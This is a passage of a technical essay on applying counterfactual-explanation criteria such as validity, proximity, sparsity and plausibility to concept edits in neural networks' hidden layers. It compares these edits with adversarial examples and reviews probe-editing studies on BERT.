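# Applying the plausibility requirements of counterfactual explanations to concept edits in hidden layers

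## Counterfactual explanations and concept edits in hidden layers

A counterfactual explanation accounts for an automated decision by describing a changed version of the input, close to the original, for which the model would have given a different, specified output. The idea belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning research that tries to make models' outputs understandable to the people who build the models or are affected by them. A concept edit is similar, but it changes the numbers a neural network computes between input and output rather than the input itself, so that they encode a different value of some concept a human would recognise. The rest of the network then runs on the changed numbers.

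Researchers often compute counterfactual explanations and concept edits with nearly the same formula. Over about a decade, they have worked out criteria for a good counterfactual explanation, but they developed these criteria for inputs such as loan applications, medical records and photographs. It is not obvious how many of them apply to a network's hidden layers.

### A refused loan

In the standard example of a counterfactual explanation, a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people explanations of this form so that they could understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again. It argued that such explanations don't require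 an account of the model's internal logic, which in a modern network may involve millions of interacting variables. The technique therefore began as a way to avoid the hidden layers, although it was later used inside them.

Write x for the applicant's data, f for the trained model, y′ for the output the applicant wants and x′ for the changed data. The task is to find the nearest x′ that gets the wanted output:

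$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

A hard constraint of this kind is awkward for the gradient-based methods that work well on neural networks, so Wachter and colleagues solve a relaxed version:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term is the output loss, which is zero when the model returns exactly y′ and grows as the output moves away from it. The second term, d, is the distance between the changed data and the original. The number λ sets how much the output loss counts relative to this distance. When λ is small, the best solution stays near x and misses the target, and raising λ brings the output closer to y′. In practice, one solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. The search changes the data and keeps the model's weights fixed, but it can use the same optimisers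 as training. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions, which gives the applicant several explanations to choose from.

The counterfactuals depend heavily on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1. With unweighted squared Euclidean distance, the search returned students whose race was 0.3 or −1.0. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search raised one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4 and lowered another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even absurd changes in them added little to the distance.

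Their suggested distance adds up absolute differences and divides each by the typical spread of that feature in the data:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k from its own median. A large change in a feature that varies widely across people now adds little to the total distance. Adding absolute differences instead of squared ones also favours solutions that leave most features unchanged. Under this distance, the counterfactuals kept the grade-point averages fixed and changed only the exam score, except that for the two students coded as black they also changed race. Nobody can act on advice to change race, but such an explanation gives a student strong grounds for a complaint.

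### Five requirements and the reasons for them

*Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) lists five common requirements for counterfactual explanations: validity, similarity (more often called proximity), sparsity, actionability and plausibility. The reasons for these requirements are of rather different kinds.

Validity means that the change achieves the requested result. If the model would still refuse the applicant at £45,000, the explanation is false. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) add in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that the promise to the applicant holds only if the bank is still using the same model when the applicant returns.

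Proximity means that x′ lies close to x under the chosen distance. Verma and colleagues imagine a mortgage applicant who could get her loan with an extra $10,000 of income. An extra $50,000 would also work, but the smaller figure is the useful one. Wachter and colleagues also give a philosophical reason for proximity, based on David Lewis's account of counterfactual statements, in which one compares the actual world with a minimally different world where the supposition holds. They concede that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since some things are easier to change than others.

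Sparsity means that few features change. It can conflict with proximity, because small changes to ten features may cover less distance than one large rise in income but make the explanation longer. The usual reason for preferring sparsity is that people follow short explanations more easily. Wachter and colleagues say that sparse counterfactuals are easier to communicate and understand, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites cognitive science research reporting that people generally prefer concise explanations. However, *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) describes the preference for sparsity as often argued for but not generally accepted.

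A change is actionable if the person concerned could bring it about. The best-known defence of this requirement is *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018), which defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things within their control. Without recourse, a refused applicant will be refused for as long as the bank uses the model, and has no influence over a decision that affects their livelihood. This argument is about autonomy, so it would hold even if the applicant understood the model perfectly. Ustun and colleagues distinguish features that cannot change at all from those that can change in only one direction, such as having a doctorate, which a person can gain but not lose. In their hypothetical example, a refused borrower gets a list of options, such as going from five credit cards to three or reducing a debt from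 $3,250 to $1,000. When no permitted change would reverse the decision, their method proves that none exists, and the applicant is told so.

Plausibility means that the changed case could realistically occur. Verma and colleagues argue that an applicant would find it hard to trust an explanation that combines features in a way unlike anything the classifier had seen. Němeček and colleagues stress the more practical benefit that a client might actually reach a realistic case. Wachter and colleagues arrived at the requirement by considering image classifiers, where the nearest input with a different output is often an adversarial example, a picture that looks unchanged to a human. They concluded that whether the solution comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original input.

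Requiring plausibility can make the suggested changes larger, though. Němeček and colleagues compared several methods on a refused application from a German credit dataset. Some of the methods that aim for plausibility shortened the loan by a year or more, and another cut the amount to less than a third of what was requested. A search without a plausibility term kept the requested amount and shortened the loan by one month. A realistic case that requires large changes to many features may be no easier for the applicant to reach than an unrealistic one that requires small changes.

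### What makes a case realistic

Plausibility is the hardest of the five requirements to define. Karimi and colleagues sort the existing definitions into three kinds. Domain-consistency requires each feature to take an admissible value, which rules out values such as 0.3 for race or 0.5 for number of credit cards. Density-consistency requires the case as a whole to be likely given how the features are distributed. An applicant aged nineteen with twenty-five years of employment is domain-consistent, because each value is admissible on its own, but not density-consistent. Prototype-consistency requires the case to be an actual record from the dataset or close to a typical one.

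The last of these gives the strongest assurance when the method picks an actual record, because somebody really had those features, but it leaves the fewest candidates, so the nearest may be far from the applicant. Density is a more flexible test, but the result depends on how density is estimated. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) uses the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around the new point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Other methods fit a probability model to the data and require the new point to have a high likelihood. Němeček and colleagues point out that another definition, which accepts any point lying between the applicant's nearest neighbours, can let outliers through. All of these tests need a reference distribution, and their reliability depends on how good that distribution is.

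Plausibility and actionability both rule out useless advice, but they are separate requirements. Plausibility concerns whether anyone could realistically have the resulting profile, while actionability concerns what a particular person can do from their current situation. Karimi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Middle Eastern doctoral student who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. Students from other countries with the same field and academic record may well get visas, so a counterfactual that changes the student's birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it. A counterfactual can also be actionable but implausible, if a series of feasible steps leads to a profile so unusual that the model cannot classify it with confidence.

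Recent papers still disagree about whether plausibility belongs in the definition of a counterfactual or a recourse. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, define a counterfactual as any case that receives the desired prediction. It is feasible if it respects the limits on what the person can change and the known causal links between features (for instance, earning a degree takes time, so the person's age must also increase). A feasible counterfactual is a recourse if it is also proximal (measured by the sum of absolute changes) and sparse (measured by the number of changed features). They consider plausibility desirable but deliberately leave it out of the definition. Furman and colleagues (2026) include it, requiring a counterfactual to receive the target class, lie close to the original, be a plausible sample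 and change as few attributes as possible. Their method scores each requirement and multiplies the scores, so a zero on one gives a zero overall, although a user can switch individual scores off.

### Whether people bear the reasons out

Several of these reasons are claims about human psychology, so experiments with people can test them. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, did this with a game in which players feed unfamiliar plants to a pack of aliens to make the pack grow. After every second round, the players learned what choice would have worked better. One group received the closest counterfactual, and the other received counterfactuals from the model's training data, which makes them plausible in the prototype sense. The researchers expected plausibility to help, but among the 74 players whose data they kept, the group with the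 closest counterfactuals did better, with clear differences in the last two of twelve rounds. The two groups rated the explanations about equally useful.

They suggest that people may judge a counterfactual plausible when it resembles what actually happened, whereas the computational definition depends only on whether it resembles the data. Beginners in an alien zoo also don't know which diets are common. A loan applicant who knows what ordinary incomes and debts look like might react differently, so the result does not refute the plausibility requirement for loans. It does show that realism measured against a dataset can differ from realism as judged by a reader.

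In a broader test, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven automatic measures. Across all the explanations, the standard measures of sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data had almost no correlation with a combined quality score. The results varied somewhat by topic: people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, while they seemed to like fuller explanations for obesity. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so a modest general preference for short explanations remains possible.

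Proximity predicts users' preferences better when the distance is tailored to the individual. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a model that weights each feature by how hard the user thinks it would be to change. The model predicted which counterfactual a user would prefer with about 84 per cent accuracy, clearly better than measures such as plain proximity. This fits the original reason for proximity, which is that Alice wants the smallest change because she has to make it herself.

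### Hidden states, probes and concept edits

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. The vector at an intermediate layer for a particular input is called the hidden state, or activation. Suppose a network identifies bird species in photographs, and its input is a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, a black bird with a red patch on its shoulder. An intermediate layer produces a hidden state of perhaps a thousand numbers, from which the remaining layers compute the species.

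The red patch is a concept, meaning a property that people understand and can label. Usually no single number in the hidden state represents it. To test whether the hidden state contains this information, researchers train a probe, a small model that takes hidden states as input and predicts the value of the concept. They run many labelled photographs through the network, record the hidden states, and fit the probe to the labels. For the blackbird, a good probe would return a value near 1 for "red shoulder patch".

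A concept edit changes the hidden state until the probe returns a value near 0, and the remaining layers then run on the edited state. If the network now names a different species, that is some evidence that it was using the patch. If the answer stays the same, the later layers may be relying on something else, such as the shape of the beak. An edit can also correct a mistake, when a person can see a patch that the probe has missed.

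*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) applies this procedure to networks trained without concept labels. A parameter λ again sets the balance, this time between agreement with the requested concept values and closeness to the original hidden state. According to the paper, such edits are meaningful only to the extent that the activations carry information about the concept and the probe can learn to predict it accurately. Some networks should not respond to these edits, because a well-trained network does not need concepts that are irrelevant to its task.

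In the loan example, a change is valid if it makes the model produce the new decision, but a concept edit is valid if it makes the probe, a separate and smaller model trained to read the first, output the new concept value. A concept edit can therefore be valid whatever its effect on the network's final output.

### Two manifolds

Researchers usually judge an input's plausibility against the data manifold, the small, typically curved part of input space where real inputs lie. For example, almost every possible arrangement of pixels is noise, and photographs of birds occupy only a tiny region of pixel space. Verma and colleagues illustrate the idea with two routes across a model's decision boundary, a shorter one that leaves the region of the training data and a longer one that stays inside it. A plausibility term in the formula makes the longer route preferable.

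The counterpart for hidden states is the activation manifold. *MANCE* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, assumes that the states produced by natural inputs occupy a structured, lower-dimensional region of the available space, whose shape depends on both the network and the data. An edit that adds a vector δ to a hidden state respects the manifold if the result still lies on it, whereas an unconstrained edit can move the state any distance in any direction. This definition does not depend on how researchers estimate the manifold. They cannot observe it directly, so they must infer its shape from a finite collection of hidden states.

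*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) takes a language model's average hidden state for each day of the week and fits a manifold to the activations. It then compares two paths from Tuesday to Friday, one along the manifold and one in a straight line. If the manifold curves, the straight path passes through states that ordinary inputs do not produce, even though both of its endpoints are normal.

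*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses a stricter test that depends on the edit's purpose. If an edit is supposed to turn a hidden state into one of class K, the result counts as divergent when it falls outside the set of states that inputs of class K naturally produce. By that standard, a blackbird's edited hidden state should resemble that of a bird without a red patch, not just that of any photograph.

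The data manifold reflects facts about the world, such as people's incomes and birds' wings, so it exists whether or not anyone trains a model. The activation manifold, despite the shared name, is partly a product of the network, and retraining the network would change it. An applicant can judge whether a proposed income is realistic, but no one has comparable intuitions about a thousand activations.

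The formula of Wachter and colleagues can also be applied to hidden layers. If the hidden state replaces the applicant's data, the probe replaces the bank's model and the new concept value replaces the loan, the formula describes how to make a concept edit. The reasons for the requirements are harder to transfer, because most of them involve a person who reads the explanation, decides whether to believe it and may then have to earn another £15,000 a year. It is therefore an open question which requirements still make sense for changes to a hidden state, and what reasons would support them.

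## How counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples, and whether probe edits do

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that exposes a weakness in a model by making it give a wrong output. In the usual demonstration, pixel changes too small to see cause a classifier to mislabel, with high confidence, a photograph it had classified correctly. A counterfactual explanation is also a nearby input with a different output, but its purpose is to help a person understand the model's decision. A method for computing counterfactual explanations could therefore return adversarial examples by accident, and a method that edits hidden states with the same formula could have the same problem.

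### One search with two uses

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the searches for counterfactuals and adversarial examples as the same constrained problem from the loan example: find the x′ nearest to x for which the model outputs y′. Early work on adversarial examples measured nearness by Euclidean distance, but changing the distance does not change the form of the problem. Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest change that alters an image's classification as "a counterfactual by a different name", and note that optimisation techniques from the adversarial literature also work for counterfactuals.

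The overlap extends beyond images. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a rejected loan applicant who learns that she would have been approved with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. She might also find that the model favours people with more pets, and claim two more than she has, since the bank probably won't ask for proof. A search for changes to the application that would reverse the decision could find either one.

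Two methods can share a formula and still return different answers, because their loss functions, distances and stopping rules differ. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far apart the answers can be. They compared the method of Wachter and colleagues with two well-known attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a misclassification loss, weighted by a constant c, plus the distance from the original input. DeepFool steps towards the decision boundary until the model's answer changes. The main assumption of the analysis is that the model's score, the number it converts into a decision, is linear near x:

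$$f(x) = w^\top x + b$$

The vector w records how strongly each feature moves the score. Let s be the target score and m = s − f(x) the gap that the change has to close. Pawelczyk and colleagues use squared Euclidean distance, and their λ multiplies the distance instead of the output loss, so a small λ now favours hitting the target. The counterfactual method then changes the input by

$$\delta = m\,(ww^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} w = \frac{m}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w$$

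where I is the identity matrix. DeepFool's step is −f(x)w/‖w‖², and the Carlini–Wagner attack moves the input by cw. All three go in the direction of w and differ only in how far they go. If the target score is zero, which is the decision boundary, the counterfactual approaches DeepFool's answer as λ shrinks to zero. It approaches the Carlini–Wagner answer if c equals m/‖w‖². (The paper names a particular non-zero λ for an exact match, but this looks like a slip, since by its own formula any positive λ leaves the counterfactual short of the target.)

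For other settings, they derive an upper limit on the distance between the counterfactual and the Carlini–Wagner example:

$$\lVert x_{\mathrm{CF}} - x_{\mathrm{CW}} \rVert_p \le \left\lVert \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{ww^\top}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert_2^2}\right)(s - f(x)) - cI \right\rVert_p \lVert w \rVert_p$$

The first factor on the right compares how far the two methods move, and the second measures how steeply the score changes with the input. The limit for DeepFool has the same form, with −f(x)/‖w‖² in place of c. Inputs near the decision boundary have a small gap to cross, so the two answers tend to be close together.

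Pawelczyk and colleagues checked these limits on data about income (48,842 people), bail decisions (10,000) and German credit applications (1,000), using logistic regression and neural networks. The measured Euclidean distances never exceeded the limits. They were close to the limits on the credit data and further below on the income data, where the score was steeper. The researchers also ranked the features by how much each method changed them. For the neural networks, the average rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) between the counterfactuals and the two attacks was 0.93 and 0.97 on the bail data, and 0.92 and 0.93 on the income data.

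This comparison used simple counterfactuals. To treat both sides equally, the researchers let every feature change, including those that no applicant could alter, and used plain Euclidean distance instead of the weighted distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend. They also did not check whether the model was right about the changed cases. The results show that the basic search returns nearly the same points whether it is used for explanation or attack, so any difference must come from something added to the search or from facts outside it.

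### Distance, realism and meaning

Wachter and colleagues proposed that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples in sparsity and plausibility. Standard attacks are not sparse, because they use distance functions that spread tiny changes over many pixels. Adversarial images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and so do not come from a possible world. They admitted that researchers would need a better account of what natural images are like before relying on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers.

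Browne and Swift reject both proposals. Against the first, they cite *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), in which changing a single pixel per image moved 68 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, to at least one wrong class. The figure was only 16 per cent for the larger photographs of ImageNet, but the objection holds even if the attack only sometimes succeeds. A one-pixel change is as sparse as a change to an image can be, and a viewer can see which pixel is different, but the pixel does not explain the classification.

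Browne and Swift object to the second proposal, pointing out that people see manipulated images every day and that some adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. It is hard to call such images impossible. This reply works better against the philosophical version of the claim than against the statistical one, because an image can exist and still be very unlikely under the reference distribution that a plausibility test uses.

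Browne and Swift attribute the difference to what the changed dimensions mean. Income and exam scores are meaningful to the people whose decisions depend on them, whereas it would be absurd to tell someone that a picture shows a building because of the redness of one pixel. A list of pixel values and a list of incomes are mathematically alike, so they conclude that improving the search cannot supply the missing meaning. For networks that work on raw pixels, they suggest looking for it in the hidden layers. In their imagined explanation, a network labelled an image "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car".

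This is a concept edit of a single neuron, presented as a counterfactual explanation. Browne and Swift call the example contrived because few neurons have such a clear meaning. They describe one neuron that responds to many kinds of sports ball, but another that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A probe can avoid part of this difficulty by reading a concept from many neurons at once.

Freiesleben agrees that the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples involves meaning but doubts that meaningful features can define it. Researchers have attacked models of tabular data, whose features are meaningful, by changing the features that experts consider irrelevant to the decision. Others have produced apparently sensible counterfactual images without using any hidden concepts. Meaningful features make a counterfactual understandable, but changing them can still trick the model,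 as the applicant with the invented pets shows.

### The true label

Freiesleben's alternative starts from an imaginary classifier that correctly labels every image that has a correct label. Given a picture of a 3, the search could still find a similar picture that the classifier labels 9, which would be a good counterfactual. But that picture really would show a 9, so the label would be correct and the picture would not be an adversarial example. Since this classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, the two cannot be the same thing.

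The resulting definitions differ in two ways. A counterfactual to x is an input at the smallest possible distance from x that gets a different output. An adversarial is any input a within some chosen distance ε that gets a different output and whose output is also wrong:

$$d(a, x) < \epsilon, \qquad f(a) \neq f(x), \qquad f(a) \neq y_{\text{true}}(a)$$

A counterfactual may be right or wrong about the changed case, while an adversarial has to be wrong.

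Counterfactual explanations have a stricter proximity requirement because unnecessary changes can suggest false causes. Suppose the nearest successful application differs from a rejected one only in having a higher income, and a slightly more distant one has the same higher income but also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. Anyone who saw only the second would conclude that gender had counted against her, even if it had no effect on the model's decision. Attackers don't have this concern, and may even prefer a more distant example because it is more likely to fool other models too. Freiesleben considers proximity the less essential of the two differences. Taken literally, the requirement would also rule out most of the alternative explanations that Wachter and colleagues obtain from different random starting points, since usually only one of them is the nearest.

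The true label also helps to explain why the same search tends to produce counterfactual explanations for loan applications but adversarial examples for images. Training images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, with wide gaps between the classes, so the nearest point that a classifier assigns to another class is likely to be in a region with no training examples, where the classifier performs badly. A loan application has far fewer features, and the relations between them are simpler, so changing one or two features often leaves those relations intact.

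However, the true label is easier to find for a picture of a 3 than for a loan application. Browne and Swift observe that when an institution uses a model to decide who gets credit, the decision creates the outcome, and there is no independent fact to check it against. Repayment could serve as a check, but nobody can know whether a hypothetical applicant would have repaid. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label, and by his definition such inputs cannot be adversarial, even if they look suspicious.

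### Realistic adversarial examples

The appeal to possible worlds suggests that searching only among realistic inputs might get rid of adversarial examples. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. One of their datasets contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated. They had generated the images themselves, so they knew the data manifold exactly. For each ordinary adversarial example, they looked for the nearest image on the manifold and almost always got back the original letter. The attack had moved the image off the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same for handwritten characters, where they had to estimate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

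So far this supports Wachter and colleagues. But Stutz and colleagues then restricted the attack to the manifold. They used a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. They changed the latent code instead of the pixels, so they considered only images that the generator could produce. Misclassified images were much harder to find this way, but they found some. In one, a handwritten 8 had lost its tail, and in another, a pullover had lost its collar.

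A realistic change can also turn a 5 into a 6, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer. Stutz and colleagues therefore build the true label into their definition. For an image x with label y, the changed image x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every } y' \neq y$$

where p is the real distribution of images and labels. The original label must still be the most probable one for the changed image, and the classifier must miss it. Nobody knows p for real photographs, so the researchers trained a separate generator for each class and assumed that whatever the generator for 5s drew was a 5.

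These examples behaved like ordinary mistakes. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, both the classifier's error rate on normal test images and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. For classifiers not trained to resist attacks, the success rate of unrestricted attacks hardly depended on the test error. The link between test error and the success of on-manifold attacks was weaker for pictures of clothing, for which the generators were less accurate.

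Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use almost the same search to produce explanations. They encode an image as a latent code z and repeatedly move z in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the wanted class:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

Here G is the generator and η is the size of each step. They call the method Counterfactual Attacks and say it amounts to making an adversarial example on the data manifold. In one case, a classifier mistook a handwritten 6 for a 0, giving 6 a probability of only 0.15. Over 1,000 steps, the stroke at the top left grew longer and the probability of 6 rose to 0.70. In another, a 4 turned into a 9 as its left prong curled over.

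Stutz and colleagues would not count the new 9 as adversarial, because it is a 9. They use one generator per class to hold the true label fixed, whereas Goldwasser and Hooker let the true label change along with the classifier's answer. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar overlap in tabular data. They compared a counterfactual method with an attack, both of which search a generative model's latent space. The two solve the same problem if they use the same generator and encoder and may change every feature. With neural networks, the average rank correlation between their changes was 1.00 on the bail data and 0.98 on the income data. A plausibility requirement therefore excludes many adversarial examples but not the realistic ones, which only the true label distinguishes from genuine counterfactuals.

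### Edits that fool only the probe

In a concept edit, the probe takes the place of the bank's model, so the equivalent of an adversarial example is a changed hidden state for which the probe gives the wrong output. Browne and Swift hoped to find explanations in the hidden layers, but their account of meaning allows such errors. They hold that a neuron means "hubcap" to the extent that its activation reliably correlates with hubcaps. That correlation comes from ordinary images and may not hold after a researcher sets the neuron to 0.87 by hand. A probe has the same weakness because it usually learns only from unedited states.

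Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, found a case where the probe's output and the network's behaviour did not match. They trained probes to predict a sentence's grammatical structure from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They then adjusted a hidden state by gradient descent until the probe predicted a different structure. The test sentences had two possible readings. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling", the missing word is "were" if she saw both of them falling, and "was" if only the dog fell. With the best probe, edits towards the first reading made BERT more likely to choose a plural verb, as expected if BERT uses the structure.

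The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of BERT that others had fine-tuned to answer questions. The probe again recovered the intended structure from the edited states, but the model's answers did not change to match it. The answers depended more on which layer was edited than on which reading the edit was meant to produce. The edits were valid as concept edits, but the researchers learned little from them about how the model works.

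Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that their edits resemble adversarial attacks, but give two differences. First, they want states that change both the probe's output and the model's. Second, both of their target structures are valid readings of the sentence, whereas an attack on an image aims for a wrong class. The second point is close to Freiesleben's criterion. It establishes that the sentence can have the requested structure, but not that the edited state encodes that structure in a form the rest of the network can use.

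In a later paper, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) imagine a hidden state that contains two identical copies of the same grammatical information. The later layers use the first copy, but the probe happens to have learned to use the second. Gradient descent through the probe changes only the numbers that the probe uses, so the first copy stays the same and so does the model's output. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the grammatical information.

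BERT's hidden states contain this kind of redundancy. Each word has a state of 768 numbers, and the researchers estimated how much information these carry about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half of the state carried about 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second half about 2.6, and the whole state only 2.7. If the two halves had carried separate information, the whole would have carried nearly 4.8.

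Their remedy is to hide a random part of the hidden state from the probe at each training step, so that the probe cannot depend on a single copy of the information. Edits through these probes shifted BERT's predictions more than the earlier method did, and had effects in some further-trained models where that method had found none. Writing grammatical information into a question-answering model's hidden states could even improve its performance, which would be hard to explain if the model did not use grammar.

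An edit that changes only the copy of a concept's value that the probe reads looks much like an adversarial example for the probe, since a small change alters the probe's output but not the value the rest of the network uses. The comparison isn't exact, because the copy did change and the probe reads it correctly. The hidden state now contains two conflicting values, and it is unclear which one a correct probe should report.

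### Attack algorithms as concept edits

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested concept edits made by running three standard adversarial attack algorithms, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, against a probe. Each algorithm searches for a hidden state that makes the probe output the requested value, without changing any number in the original state by more than a limit ε.

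The task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The subject, "boy", is singular, so the verb should be "locks", even though the nearer noun, "keys", is plural. The researchers edited BERT's hidden state for the missing word to change the subject's number from singular to plural or the reverse. A good edit does not change the nearer noun's number.

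To avoid asking the attacked probe whether the attack had worked, they trained separate validation probes on different sentences. They balanced these sentences so that the number of one noun gave no clue to the number of the other. Completeness measures how closely the validation probe's output matches the requested value:

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}_Z, P^*_Z)$$

Here δ is the total variation distance between the validation probe's output after the edit and the ideal output. For an edit from singular to plural, completeness is the probability that the validation probe assigns to "plural". Selectivity measures how little the edit disturbs the reading of the other noun. It equals 1 if that reading stays the same and 0 if it changes as much as possible. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either is low.

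The table gives the averages for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. AlterRep pushes the hidden state across the boundaries of linear probes. INLP and RLACE try to remove all information about number rather than set a new value.

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | attack on the probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
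| PGD | attack on the probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | attack on the probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | linear, sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | linear, removes the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, removes the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The attacks mostly worked on a probe they had not targeted, so they did more than exploit the quirks of one small network. But adversarial examples often transfer between models trained for the same task, and the two probes had learned the same task from the same kind of hidden state. Their agreement therefore does not prove that BERT uses the state the way the probes do.

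Low selectivity is the more worrying result. An attack meant to change the number of the subject also changed much of what the validation probe detected about the other noun. Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that if a powerful edit damages other information, a researcher cannot tell whether the model's behaviour changed because of the intended concept or the damage. In the experiment by Canby and colleagues, BERT originally chose the right verb 98.62 per cent of the time. After AlterRep it almost always chose the wrong one, as one would expect if the edit made it treat singular subjects as plural and vice versa. The attacks could do this only with ε above its most reliable setting, where they disturbed the information about the other noun even more.

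Attack algorithms do not always cause side effects this large. In layers 1 to 9, the three attacks were the most reliable methods, and PGD and FGSM at layer 4 had the best balance of completeness and selectivity in the study. AlterRep overtook them only in layers 10 to 12. But the researchers measured the effect on BERT's choice of verb only for edits to the final layer, so the good scores in the earlier layers still depend on the validation probes. The experiment also covers only one small model and two properties, each with two values.

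### Whether an edited state has a true label

A probe's reading of a state can only be called wrong if there is a correct label to compare it with. For an unedited state, the input sentence supplies that label, since anyone can see that "boy" is singular. An edited state comes from the same sentence, but the edit was meant to make it encode a plural. If the original label still applies, every successful concept edit is an adversarial example for the probe, and if the requested label applies instead, none is. In both cases, the label cannot separate good edits from bad ones.

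A better label would come from another input. If a sentence with a plural subject produces exactly the edited state, the probe's plural label is correct, but it is difficult to determine whether such a sentence exists. A looser test, suggested by the definition that Stutz and colleagues use for images, is to find the most common concept value among inputs whose hidden states are close to the edited one. This works on the activation manifold, but far from it there are no unedited states to compare, so the edited state has no true label. It then cannot be adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, but this does not show that the edit succeeded, because the requested label has no more support than any other.

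One could also take the label from the later layers. If BERT goes on to produce a plural verb, the state counts as encoding a plural, because BERT uses it as one. This requires knowing how the concept should affect the output, and it can't label concepts that the network doesn't use. The output may also be right for the wrong reason, if the edited state activates pathways that ordinary inputs don't.

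The lack of a true label may already have affected the measurements of Canby and colleagues. In their experiment, INLP removes the subject's number and AlterRep reverses it, using the same trained classifiers, yet INLP's completeness score is 0.33 and AlterRep's is 1.00. They suggest this may be because no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The validation probe was therefore never trained on a hidden state from such a sentence, and no example could teach it the correct reading. For the reversed number, however, a researcher can replace "boy" with "boys", run the new sentence through BERT and look at the hidden state it produces.

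## Editing a classifier's hidden layer through a concept probe

Researchers edited BERT's hidden states to learn how the model works. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Laguna, Marcinkevičs, Vandenhirtz and Vogt, uses a similar edit to correct a classifier. The method is meant for users such as a doctor who sees a fracture on a chest X-ray that the network failed to detect and wants the prediction to reflect it. The method takes its formula almost unchanged from counterfactual explanations, and an appendix examines whether the edited states stay plausible.

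### From a corrected concept to a new prediction

The method splits a trained classifier at one layer. The layers before the split, called the encoder, turn the input x into a hidden state z. The later layers, written g, turn z into a prediction.

The first step is to train a probe q that predicts the concept values from z. This requires a validation set with concept labels, but the much larger training set can do without them. The user then chooses the concept values c′ that the state should encode, and an optimiser looks for a state z′ that satisfies the probe without moving far from z:

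$$\arg\min_{z'} \; \lambda \, \mathcal{L}^c(q(z'), c') + d(z, z')$$

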